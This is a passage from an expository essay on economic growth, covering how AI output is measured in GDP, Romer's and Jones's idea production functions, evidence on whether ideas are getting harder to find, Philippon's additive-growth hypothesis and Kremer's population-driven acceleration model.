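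Suppose a household stops paying a lawyer $10,000 for documents and gets the same documents with $10 of computing. GDP can fall by $9,990, because household purchases count as final output. If statisticians treated AI as a cheaper supplier of the same service, they would record a 99.9 percent price cut and no change in real output. If they treated it as a separate product, they would record no price cut, $10,000 less legal work and $10 more computing. The second treatment is more likely, because statisticians survey law firms about their fees. Nordhaus found the same kind of error in the price of light.

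The survey may even show rising prices. SemiAnalysis points out that if AI takes over the simplest documents, lawyers will keep the harder and more expensive ones, so their average fee will rise. Statisticians could mistake this for inflation because they have no standard unit of legal work.

Firms can cause a similar fall when they stop buying something that counts as investment and make it themselves. A custom program bought for $10,000 adds $10,000 to investment. A program the firm writes for itself also counts, but statisticians generally value it at what it cost to make. If the firm uses AI to write an equally useful program for $10, recorded investment falls by $9,990. Government services pose the same difficulty, since statisticians value much of their output at cost.

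It is unclear how often such replacements happen. In a survey by Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five American workers said AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. Work handed to a coworker was never sold separately, so replacing it does not remove a sale from the accounts.

AI also does work that nobody would have paid a person to do. In an example from SemiAnalysis, the price of a literature review falls from $2,000 to $2, so a firm orders one before every project. Valuing each additional review at $2,000 would overstate the gain, because the firm had decided most of them weren't worth that much, but a value of $2 would leave out most of the benefit from those that were worth far more to it.

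### Capacity and value

The same difficulty applies to Korinek and McKelvey's figures for the whole sector. They estimate AI GDP in 2025 at $31 trillion in 2023 prices, about the size of the American economy, but nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices. The Conversable Economist objects that more speed and power may be worth a lot to users up to some point and much less beyond it, so a 2,000 percent rise in quality-adjusted output need not mean an equal rise in value.

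Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain, and they do not claim that today's errors are large enough to change headline GDP much. They defend their index as an early indicator of what AI could produce. Better chips and free internet services still needed people's time and attention to create value, which limited their effect on the economy. If AI can replace labour, that limit weakens. Buyers would then compare the price of AI with wages instead of with the price of last year's AI, so the price might fall more slowly. Growth in AI capacity would start to raise GDP, perhaps abruptly. Governments would want warning of this, because much of their revenue comes from taxes on wages.

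The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour, which the index does not measure. The physical amount of computing is probably a more reliable indicator of capacity, because measuring it requires no benchmark scores. It has been roughly tripling each year.

Korinek and McKelvey propose publishing such figures in a satellite account, a set of statistics that describes one part of the economy without changing headline GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has made satellite accounts for tourism, outdoor recreation and the digital economy, and it estimated that the digital economy made up 10 percent of GDP in 2022. To build one for AI, Highfill and colleagues would choose the relevant products, estimate how much of each is AI, and then calculate each industry's contribution to GDP. The official tables are detailed enough to list three kinds of powered saw blade for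 woodworking, but they combine AI with other products, which makes the second step difficult.

Statisticians could fill some gaps with chipmakers' financial reports and data on occupations. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* notes that they would also need price data from private companies until agencies collect their own. In June, the bureau's director announced that it would release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year (Arora, 2026). Such statistics can show how much the country spends on producing AI, but measuring the legal work that households no longer buy would require data on how people use AI.

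## How ideas drive growth in the standard models

Solow's model does not explain why productivity grows, and better statistics would not either. Newer models treat A as a stock of ideas, such as designs, recipes and software, which people add to through research. Growth economists usually scale A so that a 1 percent rise increases output per worker by 1 percent after capital has adjusted. The growth rates of A below use that scale.

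### Ideas and increasing returns

Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) compares a design for a new product with a skill such as the ability to add. A person who can add cannot work in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. A design costs almost nothing to copy, and any number of factories can use it at the same time. Economists call such goods nonrival. Capital is rival. Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) points out that a million workers need a million computers, but a spreadsheet program only has to be written once. Output per person therefore depends on capital per person and on the total stock of ideas, rather than ideas per person.

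Romer gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. It then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no more engineering, because both factories can use the same design. Suppose it also doubles the engineering time and gets a 30-megabyte drive. It now makes 200,000 drives a year, which together hold three times as much data as the original 100,000. Doubling every input has tripled output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

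Increasing returns make it hard to recover the cost of developing an idea. If competition pushed the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, sales would cover the factory and wages but leave nothing for the design. In Romer's model, inventors therefore hold patents, which let them charge more than the production cost. A patent stops rivals from making the product, but they can still study it and use what they learn to invent something else. Inventors collect only part of the benefit of their work, so the economy does too little research.

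### Romer's equation and Jones's objection

Romer assumed that knowledge grows according to a simple equation:

dA/dt = δ R A

Here dA/dt is the new knowledge produced each year, R is research effort, and δ is a constant for how productive research is. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, δR. If a million researchers produce growth of 2 percent a year, the same million will sustain that rate forever. They add more knowledge each year than the year before because they have more to build on. Romer argues that an engineer today is more productive than an equally educated engineer a century ago because others have solved many design problems since.

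Two million researchers would produce 4 percent growth forever. A subsidy that permanently increased research would therefore permanently raise the growth rate. Romer acknowledged that this result came from making new knowledge exactly proportional to A, so that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose that form partly for convenience and partly because he saw no evidence that research opportunities were running out.

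Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the data from industrialised economies contradict this prediction. The number of American scientists and engineers in research had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s. According to Romer's equation, growth of 2 percent should have become growth of 10 percent, but growth had not sped up at all. Jones kept Romer's account of why firms do research and changed the equation. The general form is the idea production function:

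dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ

- λ measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If they duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. At 0.5, finding twice as many ideas takes four times as many researchers.
- φ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If φ is above zero, past discoveries make researchers more productive. If it is below zero, researchers have already made the easy discoveries and new ones take more work. If it is exactly zero, a constant number of researchers adds a constant amount to A each year, which is additive growth.

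In Romer's version, λ and φ are both 1. For other values, the growth rate of A is:

g = δ R^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, the denominator rises as knowledge accumulates, so a constant number of researchers produces a falling growth rate, even if φ is 0.5 and past discoveries help a good deal. If φ is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising and growth is hyperbolic. A constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate only if φ is exactly 1.

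With φ below 1, growth can still be steady if research effort rises fast enough. Let n be the growth rate of research effort. The numerator then grows at λn and the denominator at (1 − φ)g. The growth rate is constant when these are equal, which gives:

g = λn / (1 − φ) = n / β, where β = (1 − φ) / λ

The larger β is, the faster ideas become harder to find. Economists call growth in this model semi-endogenous because it comes from research but lasts only while research effort keeps rising. Jones puts β at roughly 3 for the American economy. If β is 3.1 and research effort grows 1 percent a year, lasting growth is 1 / 3.1, about 0.3 percent a year.

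In this model, doubling research effort once and then letting it grow at its old rate raises the level of A but not its long-run growth rate. With β at 3.1, A ends up 25 percent higher than it would have been (2^(1/3.1) = 1.25). Growth can take a long time to return to its earlier rate. Jones considers an economy that is growing 2 percent a year when its long-run rate is 1 percent. Its growth rate falls halfway to the long-run rate in 14 years if β is 3, but in 203 years if β is 0.2. In the second case, a government deciding whether to subsidise research could use Romer's model with little error.

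### How growth stayed at 2 percent

Lasting growth of 0.3 percent is far below the historical American rate of 2 percent. Jones attributes most of the difference to changes that raised output for decades but cannot continue indefinitely. The table gives his approximate breakdown of growth in output per person since the 1950s.

| Source of growth | Points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| More education per worker | 0.5 | Years people can spend in school |
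| More of the population in work | 0.2 | The share cannot pass 100 percent |
| Less misallocation of workers and capital | 0.3 | Misallocation cannot fall below zero |
| More of the workforce in research | 0.7 | The share cannot pass 100 percent |
| A larger workforce, and so more researchers | 0.3 | Population growth |
| Total | 2.0 | |

Average schooling rose by a little under a year per decade in the twentieth century. An extra year raises a worker's output by 5 to 7 percent, so this added about half a percentage point to annual growth. But since the 1990s the share of young Americans finishing high school has levelled off at about 85 percent, and the share finishing a four-year degree at about a third. More schooling for researchers has the same limit. A researcher with twenty years of education is more productive than an untrained one, but once every researcher has that much, the gain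 stops growing.

The share of American workers doing research and development (R&D) rose from about a quarter of 1 percent in 1950 to more than three quarters of 1 percent in 1993, according to Jones (2002). In the breakdown above, Jones inferred the contribution of this rise by subtracting the other sources of growth, which left about 1 point for new ideas. If β is 3, research effort had to grow 3 percent a year to produce that point. The workforce grew 1 percent a year, so the share of workers in research must have grown 2 percent a year.

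This calculation depends on the value of β, and Jones notes that other values are possible. Official figures probably undercount research, because they leave out most of the effort that goes into starting new firms. It is also unclear how much of the research done in Germany, Japan or China to count. Jones (2023) emphasises in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* that the relevant number in the long run is the number of researchers worldwide, because Americans use ideas from all over the world.

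Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, estimated that ideas contributed 1.61 percent a year to growth while research effort grew 4.2 percent a year, which makes β about 2.6. If official statistics missed 0.54 points of annual growth, as Aghion and colleagues estimated, and ideas produced that growth too, β would be 4.2 / 2.15, or about 2.0. Research effort growing 1 percent a year would then sustain growth of 0.5 percent instead of 0.4, but growth would still slow a great deal once its temporary sources ran out.

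The slowdown would be gradual. Suppose growth in research effort fell from 3 percent a year to 1 percent and β is 3. Growth from ideas would decline from 1 percent towards 0.33 percent, getting halfway in about 29 years. If research effort stopped growing, growth from ideas would fall to 0.5 percent after 33 years and 0.25 percent after a century. If research effort shrank by a constant percentage every year, as it eventually would with a shrinking population, researchers would only ever add a finite amount to A, so output per person would level off.

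Jones sees several ways to postpone this. China and India have many talented people who never had the chance to become researchers, and women are still underrepresented among inventors. Bringing more of these people into research would be another level effect, but it could raise growth for decades. Machines that do research could have a larger effect, since their number need not depend on population.

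### Testing whether ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested Romer's assumption using a measure of research productivity:

research productivity = growth rate of A / effective number of researchers

In Romer's model, research productivity (TFP growth divided by research effort) is constant. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort as spending on research divided by the wages of skilled workers, which estimates the effective number of researchers. They found that research effort in the American economy as a whole rose more than twentyfold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth was flat or falling. Research productivity therefore fell by at least the same factor.

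This alone does not refute every model with constant research productivity. As an economy grows, firms make more kinds of products. If researchers spread out across them, the number working on each product might stay the same, and each product would improve at a steady rate, as Romer's equation implies. Several economists built models of this kind in the late 1990s. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied individual technologies, where such spreading out cannot explain the result.

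Computer chips are the best-known case. From the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady rate of about 35 percent a year, doubling about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. But each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If research productivity had been constant, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold too. Bloom and colleagues also examined crop yields, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and the performance of individual firms, and found falling research productivity nearly everywhere.

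Chips nevertheless have a very low β, about 0.2, compared with about 3 for the whole economy and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. This is because β compares the extra research with the improvement it produced. To keep the growth rate constant, research effort must multiply by 2^β each time the technology doubles. For chips, that is only 15 percent more research per doubling, but the technology doubled more than twenty times, so the increases compounded to about 18-fold. When β is 3, every doubling of productivity requires eight times the research effort.

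These tests measure ideas by their results. Bloom and colleagues count a new idea only if productivity, crop yields or chip density rises. If firms found plenty of ideas but something prevented those ideas from raising output, research productivity would still appear to fall.

### Whether the ideas or the growth went missing

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to separate the two steps by using patents as a direct measure of ideas. They matched American patents to Census Bureau records of private nonfarm firms from 1977 to 2021. In these records, as in the data of Bloom and colleagues, research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed about the same.

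Patents per dollar of research spending, adjusted for consumer prices, rose by about 50%. The 2025 version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* also reported that researchers had become more productive at patenting. The per-dollar measure probably understates the rise in their productivity, because spending grows faster than the number of researchers if their pay grows faster than consumer prices.

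Earlier economists had found the opposite, and Fort and colleagues can partly explain why. Many previous studies relied on companies listed on the stock market, where patents per research dollar ended the period lower than they began. But innovation shifted away from manufacturers, whose share of patents fell from more than 70 percent in the 1970s to 30 percent in the 2010s, and from listed companies, whose share fell from 63 to 55 percent.

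More patents could mean more trivial ones, so Fort and colleagues also counted other firms' citations of each patent, and identified breakthroughs by comparing each patent's text with earlier and later ones. Citations per research dollar rose. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged during the computer and internet boom and then dropped, but finished above their starting level. Firms also got more patents from additional research. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent typically obtained about 2.5 percent more patents. By the 2010s, the same increase yielded nearly 5 percent more.

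The connection between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken either. A firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker in 1977–1982, and 3.7 points more in 2012–2017. The decline was in the growth common to all the patenting firms, after accounting for their patents, size and age. This common growth rose until the early 1990s, then fell steadily to near its level at the start of the period.

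Fort and colleagues do not know why. They suggest that firms may benefit less from each other's ideas than they used to, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping competitors out. Firms with more than 10,000 workers produced 59 percent of breakthrough patents in the 1990s and about 70 percent by the 2010s. The data may also miss some of the growth, because many American firms now design products at home and make them abroad, and the records cover only sales by their American workplaces.

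The patent results are less damaging to semi-endogenous growth than the title suggests. If λ is 1, new ideas per researcher equal δ A^φ, which rises with A whenever φ is above zero. Semi-endogenous growth requires only that φ be below 1. With φ at 0.5, for example, each researcher would find more ideas every year, but the growth rate would still keep falling if the number of researchers stayed constant. Fort and colleagues similarly accept that, although their estimates show that more research leads to more patents each year, the stock of patents need not grow faster in percentage terms. They do find that the growth rate of the national patent stock increased, but research spending tripled over the same period.

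The results conflict more directly with a β of 3, which implies that φ is about −2 if λ is 1. Ideas per researcher should then have fallen sharply. Either patents are a poor measure of the ideas that matter for growth, or much of the measured decline in research productivity happened after the ideas were found. Patents leave out trade secrets and many improvements in how firms operate. The link between patents and sales is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a firm with a new patent may grow by taking customers from rivals, which adds little to national output.

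The cause of the decline may not matter much for a forecast based on past trends, because an estimate of β based on productivity growth covers both finding ideas and putting them to use. But if the cause was weaker competition or slower copying, governments might be able to reverse it, and β could fall. The Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation where Goldschlag works, argues that adding vast numbers of AI researchers would relieve the main constraint on growth if that constraint is low output per researcher, but would help less if it is turning ideas into growth.

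## Whether productivity grows by constant amounts

Romer and Charles Jones disagree about what sustains growth, but both set out to explain growth by a constant percentage. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that American productivity has not grown that way since at least the Second World War. TFP instead rises by about the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, test the claim formally. (This Jones is Callum Jones, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board.)

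They compare two processes. A is ordinary TFP, as in Solow's production function.

| | Additive | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| TFP this year | A_t = A_(t−1) + b_t + noise | A_t = A_(t−1) × (1 + g_t) × noise |
| Trend | b_t = b_(t−1) + small shock | g_t = g_(t−1) + small shock |
| Expected yearly gain once TFP has doubled | The same as before | Twice as large |

The trend can drift in both models. They differ in whether a more productive economy should expect larger gains.

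If US TFP starts at 1 in 1947 and rises by 0.025 every year, it grows by 2.5 percent at first. After 40 years TFP is 2, so the same increase is only 1.25 percent, and after 60 years growth is 1 percent. Official figures show roughly this decline. Additive growth would therefore be enough to explain the productivity slowdown.

TFP rose from 1 in 1947 to 1.9 in 1983. Over the next 36 years, the same percentage growth would have taken it to 3.6 (1.9 × 1.9), and the same absolute increase would have taken it to 2.8 (1.9 + 0.9). Philippon fitted an exponential curve and an additive one to the 1947–1983 data and extended both to 2019. The additive curve stayed close to actual TFP, while the exponential curve ended far above it.

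When TFP grows by constant amounts, output per worker in Solow's model grows by increasing amounts. Once capital has adjusted, output per worker is proportional to TFP to the power 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 if α is one third. As TFP goes from 1 to 2 to 3, output per worker goes from 1 to 2.8 to 5.2, but its percentage growth rate still falls towards zero. Philippon forecasts that, with a constant population, American output would double between 2020 and 2060 if TFP grows exponentially, with a range of 1.6 to 2.6 times its 2020 level. If TFP grows additively, output would rise by 59 percent, with a range of 42 to 76 percent.

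Philippon finds that a quadratic curve fits American GDP per person since 1890 slightly better than an exponential one, which misses by about $8,000 at the end of the period. The long record of 2 percent growth in GDP per person therefore does not rule out productivity growing by constant amounts. Both curves look good on a graph, so he compares the models by their forecasts.

### The forecasting test

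Even in ideal conditions, it takes about a decade of data to tell linear growth from exponential growth. Suppose we know that TFP starts growing at 2 percent a year, and measurements are typically off by 1 percent. After t years the two curves differ by about (0.02t)²/2, which reaches 2 percent, or two typical errors, after ten years. In practice it takes longer, because we must also estimate the trend.

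Jones and colleagues used American data for 1890–2022, leaving out 1942–1946 because of the war. For each year they estimated both trends from the data up to that point and forecast TFP ten years ahead. Each forecast was a range of outcomes with probabilities attached, and its score was the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. They began with a weight of 0.9 on the exponential model and 0.1 on the additive one, and updated the weights as the scores accumulated:

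weight on additive model = 0.1 × e^(γD) / (0.1 × e^(γD) + 0.9)

D is the additive model's lead in total score, and γ controls how strongly the weights respond to that lead. In standard Bayesian updating, γ is 1, and a lead of 3 multiplies the additive model's odds by 20. Jones and colleagues thought noisy data could easily produce a lead that size by chance, so they set γ at 0.25. The additive model's weight then reaches about one half with a lead of 9 and 94 percent with a lead of 20.

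The weight on the additive model stayed near 0.1 until the 1970s. It then rose close to 1 and stayed there, apart from a short dip in the 2000s after productivity growth picked up. The additive model's typical error in ten-year forecasts was about a third smaller than the other model's. The result also held for forecasts of five and fifteen years, and when both models allowed sudden changes in trend. Solow's original data, for 1909–1949, barely move the weights, so they could not have settled the question.

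Luck is unlikely to explain why the additive model forecasts better on US data. In a revised version of *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) simulated 5,000 economies that grew exponentially over 73 years, with the same average growth and volatility as the United States. The additive model forecast better than the exponential one in about a quarter of them, but its advantage was as large as in the real data in only 2 percent. Among simulated economies whose growth happened to slow, its advantage was that large in 4 percent.

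The test gives stronger evidence that percentage growth fell than that productivity followed a straight line. At 1 percent growth, an additive model forecasts a rise of 10 percent over ten years and an exponential model forecasts 10.5 percent, which is almost the same. Much of the exponential model's error comes from estimating its growth rate from earlier, faster years. Another model with a gradually falling growth rate might do just as well. Jones and colleagues accept that they cannot reject models with weaker curvature than the exponential, and describe the straight line as a useful approximation. The scores also overstate the evidence, because one slow year can add error to ten overlapping forecasts. Setting γ at 0.25 offsets only part of this.

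Some of the additive model's advantage comes from how it treats noise. The standard deviation of annual TFP growth was 4.9 percentage points before the Second World War and 1.5 afterwards, but the swings hardly changed in absolute amounts. An additive model with constant noise therefore fits the calmer postwar years automatically, unlike a simple exponential model.

Ege Erdil measured how much this matters in *Report likelihood ratios*, a LessWrong post. In a simple comparison, the data since 1954 were about 50 times more probable under additive growth. When Erdil let the noise shrink over time in both models, the ratio fell to 1.56, which would raise a 50 percent credence in additive growth to only 61 percent. Jones and colleagues also let volatility change in both models, and their weight on the additive model still ended near 1, but they scored ten-year forecasts over a much longer period.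 Year-to-year changes since 1954 provide little evidence about which curve is right, so the case for additive growth depends mainly on the ten-year forecasts.

### Other countries and professional forecasters

Jones and colleagues repeated the exercise for 23 countries from 1950 to 2022. The additive model had smaller ten-year errors in all but one country. They say the exception is Ireland, where multinational companies distort GDP, but their table of errors shows Greece as the exception.

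TFP in Korea and Taiwan rose along nearly straight lines, even during their "miracle" decades. Taiwan is the clearest case, with TFP rising fivefold between 1955 and 2017. The evidence for China is ambiguous, because its TFP stagnated until about 1980, then grew strongly and accelerated somewhat after 2000.

These results from 23 countries are weaker evidence than 23 independent tests would be. Most of the countries were catching up with the United States for part of the period, and catch-up growth usually slows as the gap closes, however the leading economy grows. The countries also share much of their technology, so their results are not independent.

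Nor is the increment constant everywhere. The table gives Philippon's average annual increments, with American TFP in 1947 set to 1.

| | 1947–1990 | 1991–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Denmark | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Sweden | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| Euro area | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| Japan | 0.029 | 0.012 |

In the euro area and Japan, the increment fell by more than half. Some decline was likely as catch-up growth ended, but both increments fell well below the American one. Additive growth can explain the American slowdown, but the slowdowns in the euro area and Japan remain puzzling.

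Professional forecasters appear to expect roughly additive growth. Jones and colleagues took ten-year productivity forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began collecting them in 1992, and from the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, and converted both into forecasts of TFP. The survey's forecasts fit the additive model much better than the exponential one, and so did the council's until it became more optimistic in 2017–2021. The additive model also predicted actual TFP better than either group did. These results don't show that forecasters think productivity grows by constant amounts, because someone who thinks in percentages and has noticed the slowdown would make similar forecasts.

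### Ever steeper lines

The straight line describes only the period since about 1930. To go further back, Philippon used British GDP per person as a proxy for TFP before 1930 and used American TFP afterwards. He found breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The growth rates below follow from his increments, with TFP in 1930 set to 1.

| Period | Annual increment | Growth at start (%) | Growth at end (%) |
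|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 1830–1930 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1930–2019 | 0.042 | 4.2 | 0.9 |

Philippon attributes the later breaks to general-purpose technologies. The break around 1830 was followed by the railways and industries of the nineteenth century, and the break around 1930 came when electricity and the internal combustion engine reached wide use. The break around 1650 is harder to explain because it precedes the Industrial Revolution. People may have started working more hours, which would raise GDP per person even if productivity stayed the same. The ninefold jump in 1930 is partly a result of switching from British to American data. In the American series alone, the increment grew by a factor of about 3.4.

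Philippon's full model therefore adds occasional jumps. In most years the increment stays the same. With a probability p of at most 1 percent a year, the economy gets a new increment proportional to its current TFP:

expected gain in TFP = (1 − p) × b + p × ξ × A

Here b is the current increment and ξ is the average new increment as a share of TFP. Allowing new increments makes the long-run claim much weaker. Suppose a new era begins every 100 years and starts with 2 percent growth. TFP then triples in each era, so growth averages 1.1 percent a year forever and is exponential across eras, even though it is additive within each one. Historically, each era also began with faster growth than the one before. A constant small chance of a jump does not explain this acceleration, and the model does not explain why some jumps are larger than others.

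Allowing breaks also makes almost any curve fit better. Erdil counted 11 adjustable numbers in the additive model with three breaks, and two in a plain exponential. When Erdil gave the exponential model the same number of breaks, it fitted the long British series far better than the additive one. The calculated odds were 3,742 to 1 in favour of the exponential, although Erdil distrusted the exact figure because the software may not have found the best fit for either model. For the shorter American series, Jones and colleagues allowed breaks in both models and still favoured the additive one. The evidence for additive growth is therefore strongest for the period since 1930, and it only weakly supports a general law.

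### Which series is straight

A constant error in measured growth could also make TFP growth look additive when it is not. Suppose TFP rises by 0.025 a year in the official figures, but these understate growth by half a percentage point every year, about as much as Aghion and colleagues estimate for output. The true annual increment would then have risen from 0.030 in 1947 to 0.056 in 2019. True growth would still have slowed, from 3.0 to 1.4 percent, but it would eventually settle at 0.5 percent instead of falling to zero.

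The series used by Philippon and by Jones and colleagues counts the gains from better-educated workers as TFP. When Philippon removed those gains using another dataset, he estimated that the increment fell by about 40 percent between 1947 and 2019, though the estimate is too noisy to rule out a constant increment. If rising schooling kept the increment constant, growth could slow by more than the additive model implies once schooling stops rising.

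The claim has narrowed. In 2022 Philippon wrote that the additive model fits better in every country with TFP data. In a later working paper, Jones and colleagues claim strong evidence only for the United States, where they call growth "conditionally additive". They describe the international data as consistent with this pattern.

### What counts as an idea

If growth is additive, evidence that ideas are getting harder to find should be re-examined. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that TFP has risen in a straight line since 1950 in the data that Bloom and colleagues used. Because Bloom and colleagues measured research output as percentage growth, constant increments look like falling output, even before counting the increase in researchers.

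According to an essay in an OECD book, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. As yields went from about 100 bushels per acre to 150, annual yield growth fell from 1.5 to 1 percent. Ideas therefore got harder to find if an idea is defined as a percentage improvement in yield, but not if it is defined as a fixed number of extra bushels per acre.

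The 18-fold fall in research productivity for computer chips becomes a rise of about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage. Guzey and colleagues also found that Bloom and colleagues were inconsistent, because they measured medical progress in years of life gained but crop yields in percentages, although both had risen in roughly straight lines.

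Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit and that their question was whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. If productivity rises only by constant amounts while research effort grows exponentially, exponential growth is clearly getting harder to achieve. This answers the objection to their main conclusion, but not to the popular claim that researchers are running out of ideas.

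Guzey and colleagues' second objection, which also counts against Philippon, is that TFP is a poor measure of innovation. American TFP fell about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose 16 percent. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970. If TFP depends so much on things other than innovation, its linear growth is weak evidence about how one invention leads to the next.

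### Research effort and φ

Philippon nevertheless concludes that φ is zero in the idea production function, dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ. Jones and colleagues conclude that it is close to zero for the economy as a whole. On this view, a given amount of research adds about the same amount to knowledge regardless of how much is already known.

This follows only if research effort is constant, and it has grown a great deal. Suppose research effort quadrupled while TFP doubled from 1 to 2, which is roughly what happened in the United States in the forty years after 1947. If λ is 1 and φ is 0, four times the research produces four times the increment. TFP would have been rising by 0.1 a year by 1987, and growth would have been 5 percent instead of 1.25. To keep the increment at 0.025, φ must satisfy:

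4 × 2^φ = 1, so φ = −2

If researchers duplicate much of each other's work and λ is 0.5, φ is −1. It is zero only if λ is also zero, in which case extra researchers add nothing. Constant increments with rising research effort therefore imply that ideas get harder to find, even when we count them in absolute amounts. The exact value of φ depends on how we scale A. If A measures the full effect on output per worker, as in Charles Jones's estimates, the same example gives a φ of −1 when λ is 1.

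No single value of φ fits for long. If research effort quadruples again while TFP rises from 2 to 3, φ has to be about −3.4. Philippon acknowledges this problem and suggests two ways around it. Researchers might spread out across a growing number of products, so that the number working on each stays constant. Or returns to research might diminish very steeply, an idea based on work by Charles Jones. Suppose each research project draws an idea of random quality, and only the best idea so far is useful. If very good ideas are exponentially rare, the best one improves by about the same amount each time the total number of projects doubles. Productivity then rises linearly, but only because research grows exponentially.

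If φ is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep adding the same amount to TFP forever, and doubling their number could double the increment. If returns diminish steeply, increments shrink as soon as research stops growing. We cannot tell from TFP data alone which of the two explanations is right. Fort and colleagues' patent data are evidence against steeply diminishing returns, if patents measure the ideas that raise TFP.

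Philippon also defends a low φ by imagining that the jump of 1930 had come in 1910. American output per hour today would be twice as high if growth were exponential, but only about 15 percent higher if it were additive. Philippon finds the doubling implausible, which is an argument against Romer's assumption that φ is 1. But the benefit of an early start fades in percentage terms whenever φ is below 1, so the example does not show that φ is zero.

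### If AI raises the increment

In Philippon's model, a new general-purpose technology can raise the increment if it makes a large share of existing technologies more useful, but steady improvements in existing technology do not. The question is then whether AI will cause another jump in the increment like the one around 1930.

Extending the American line to 2026 puts TFP at about 3, so an increment of 0.025 is growth of 0.8 percent. If AI raised the increment 3.4 times, as happened in the American data around 1930, growth would jump to about 2.8 percent and then decline, halving after about 35 years, when TFP had doubled. For growth to keep accelerating, each discovery would have to make later discoveries easier. Philippon's example is a microscope that leads to new medicines. The medicines improve health once, but growth becomes exponential only if they also help to build better microscopes.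 Philippon struggled to think of real cases outside computer manufacturing, and considered such a case in services "all but impossible short of a true AI revolution".

Past jumps suggest a chance of about 1 percent a year, or just under 10 percent over a decade, but this estimate is based on only three jumps in almost four centuries and uses no information about AI. A new jump would take time to confirm. Philippon estimates that someone using the same method in 1830 would not have recognised that century's jump until about 1850. A larger jump could be confirmed sooner.

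## Whether growth accelerates over the very long run

In Philippon's long series, each linear segment is steeper than the one before. The acceleration is much larger over millennia. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while a doubling in prehistory probably took thousands of years. If acceleration is the normal pattern, the steady 2 percent growth of the past 150 years may be a temporary pause that economists have wrongly treated as a general rule.

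### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains the acceleration by a loop. More people have more ideas, the ideas produce more food, and the food supports more people. In the model, output depends on technology, population P and a fixed amount of land:

Y = A P^(1−s)

Here s is land's share of income. Because land is fixed, income per person falls as population grows. Kremer follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that population rises whenever income is above a fixed level, so better technology soon leads to more people instead of higher incomes. If s is one third, a 1 percent rise in A supports 3 percent more people.

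Kremer also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use the result. The growth rate of A is then δP, which is Romer's equation with the whole population as researchers. Since population grows in proportion to A's growth rate:

growth rate of P = (δ / s) × P

A population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms, so growth is hyperbolic.

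Romer's equation sets β at zero, but the acceleration can survive even if ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, the growth rate of population is proportional to P^b, where:

b = 1 − sβ

Growth accelerates whenever b is above zero. If φ is zero, growth is additive when the number of researchers is constant. In Kremer's model, however, population keeps rising, and with land's share, s, at one third, b is two thirds and growth accelerates. If β is 3, b falls to zero and growth is only exponential. But Kremer considers one third a generous estimate of land's share, and at 10 percent, with β still at 3, b would be 0.7.

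### Testing the loop

Kremer compared the size of the world's population with its growth rate over a million years. The table gives some of the estimates.

| Year | Population (millions) | Annual growth until the next estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.005 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 |
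| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 |

Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point of extra annual growth. The fitted line passes close to the origin, as it should if growth is proportional to population.

Two things that both rise over time will be correlated even if neither causes the other, so Kremer looked for a separate test. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If the model is right, the larger regions, which started with more people, should have advanced faster.

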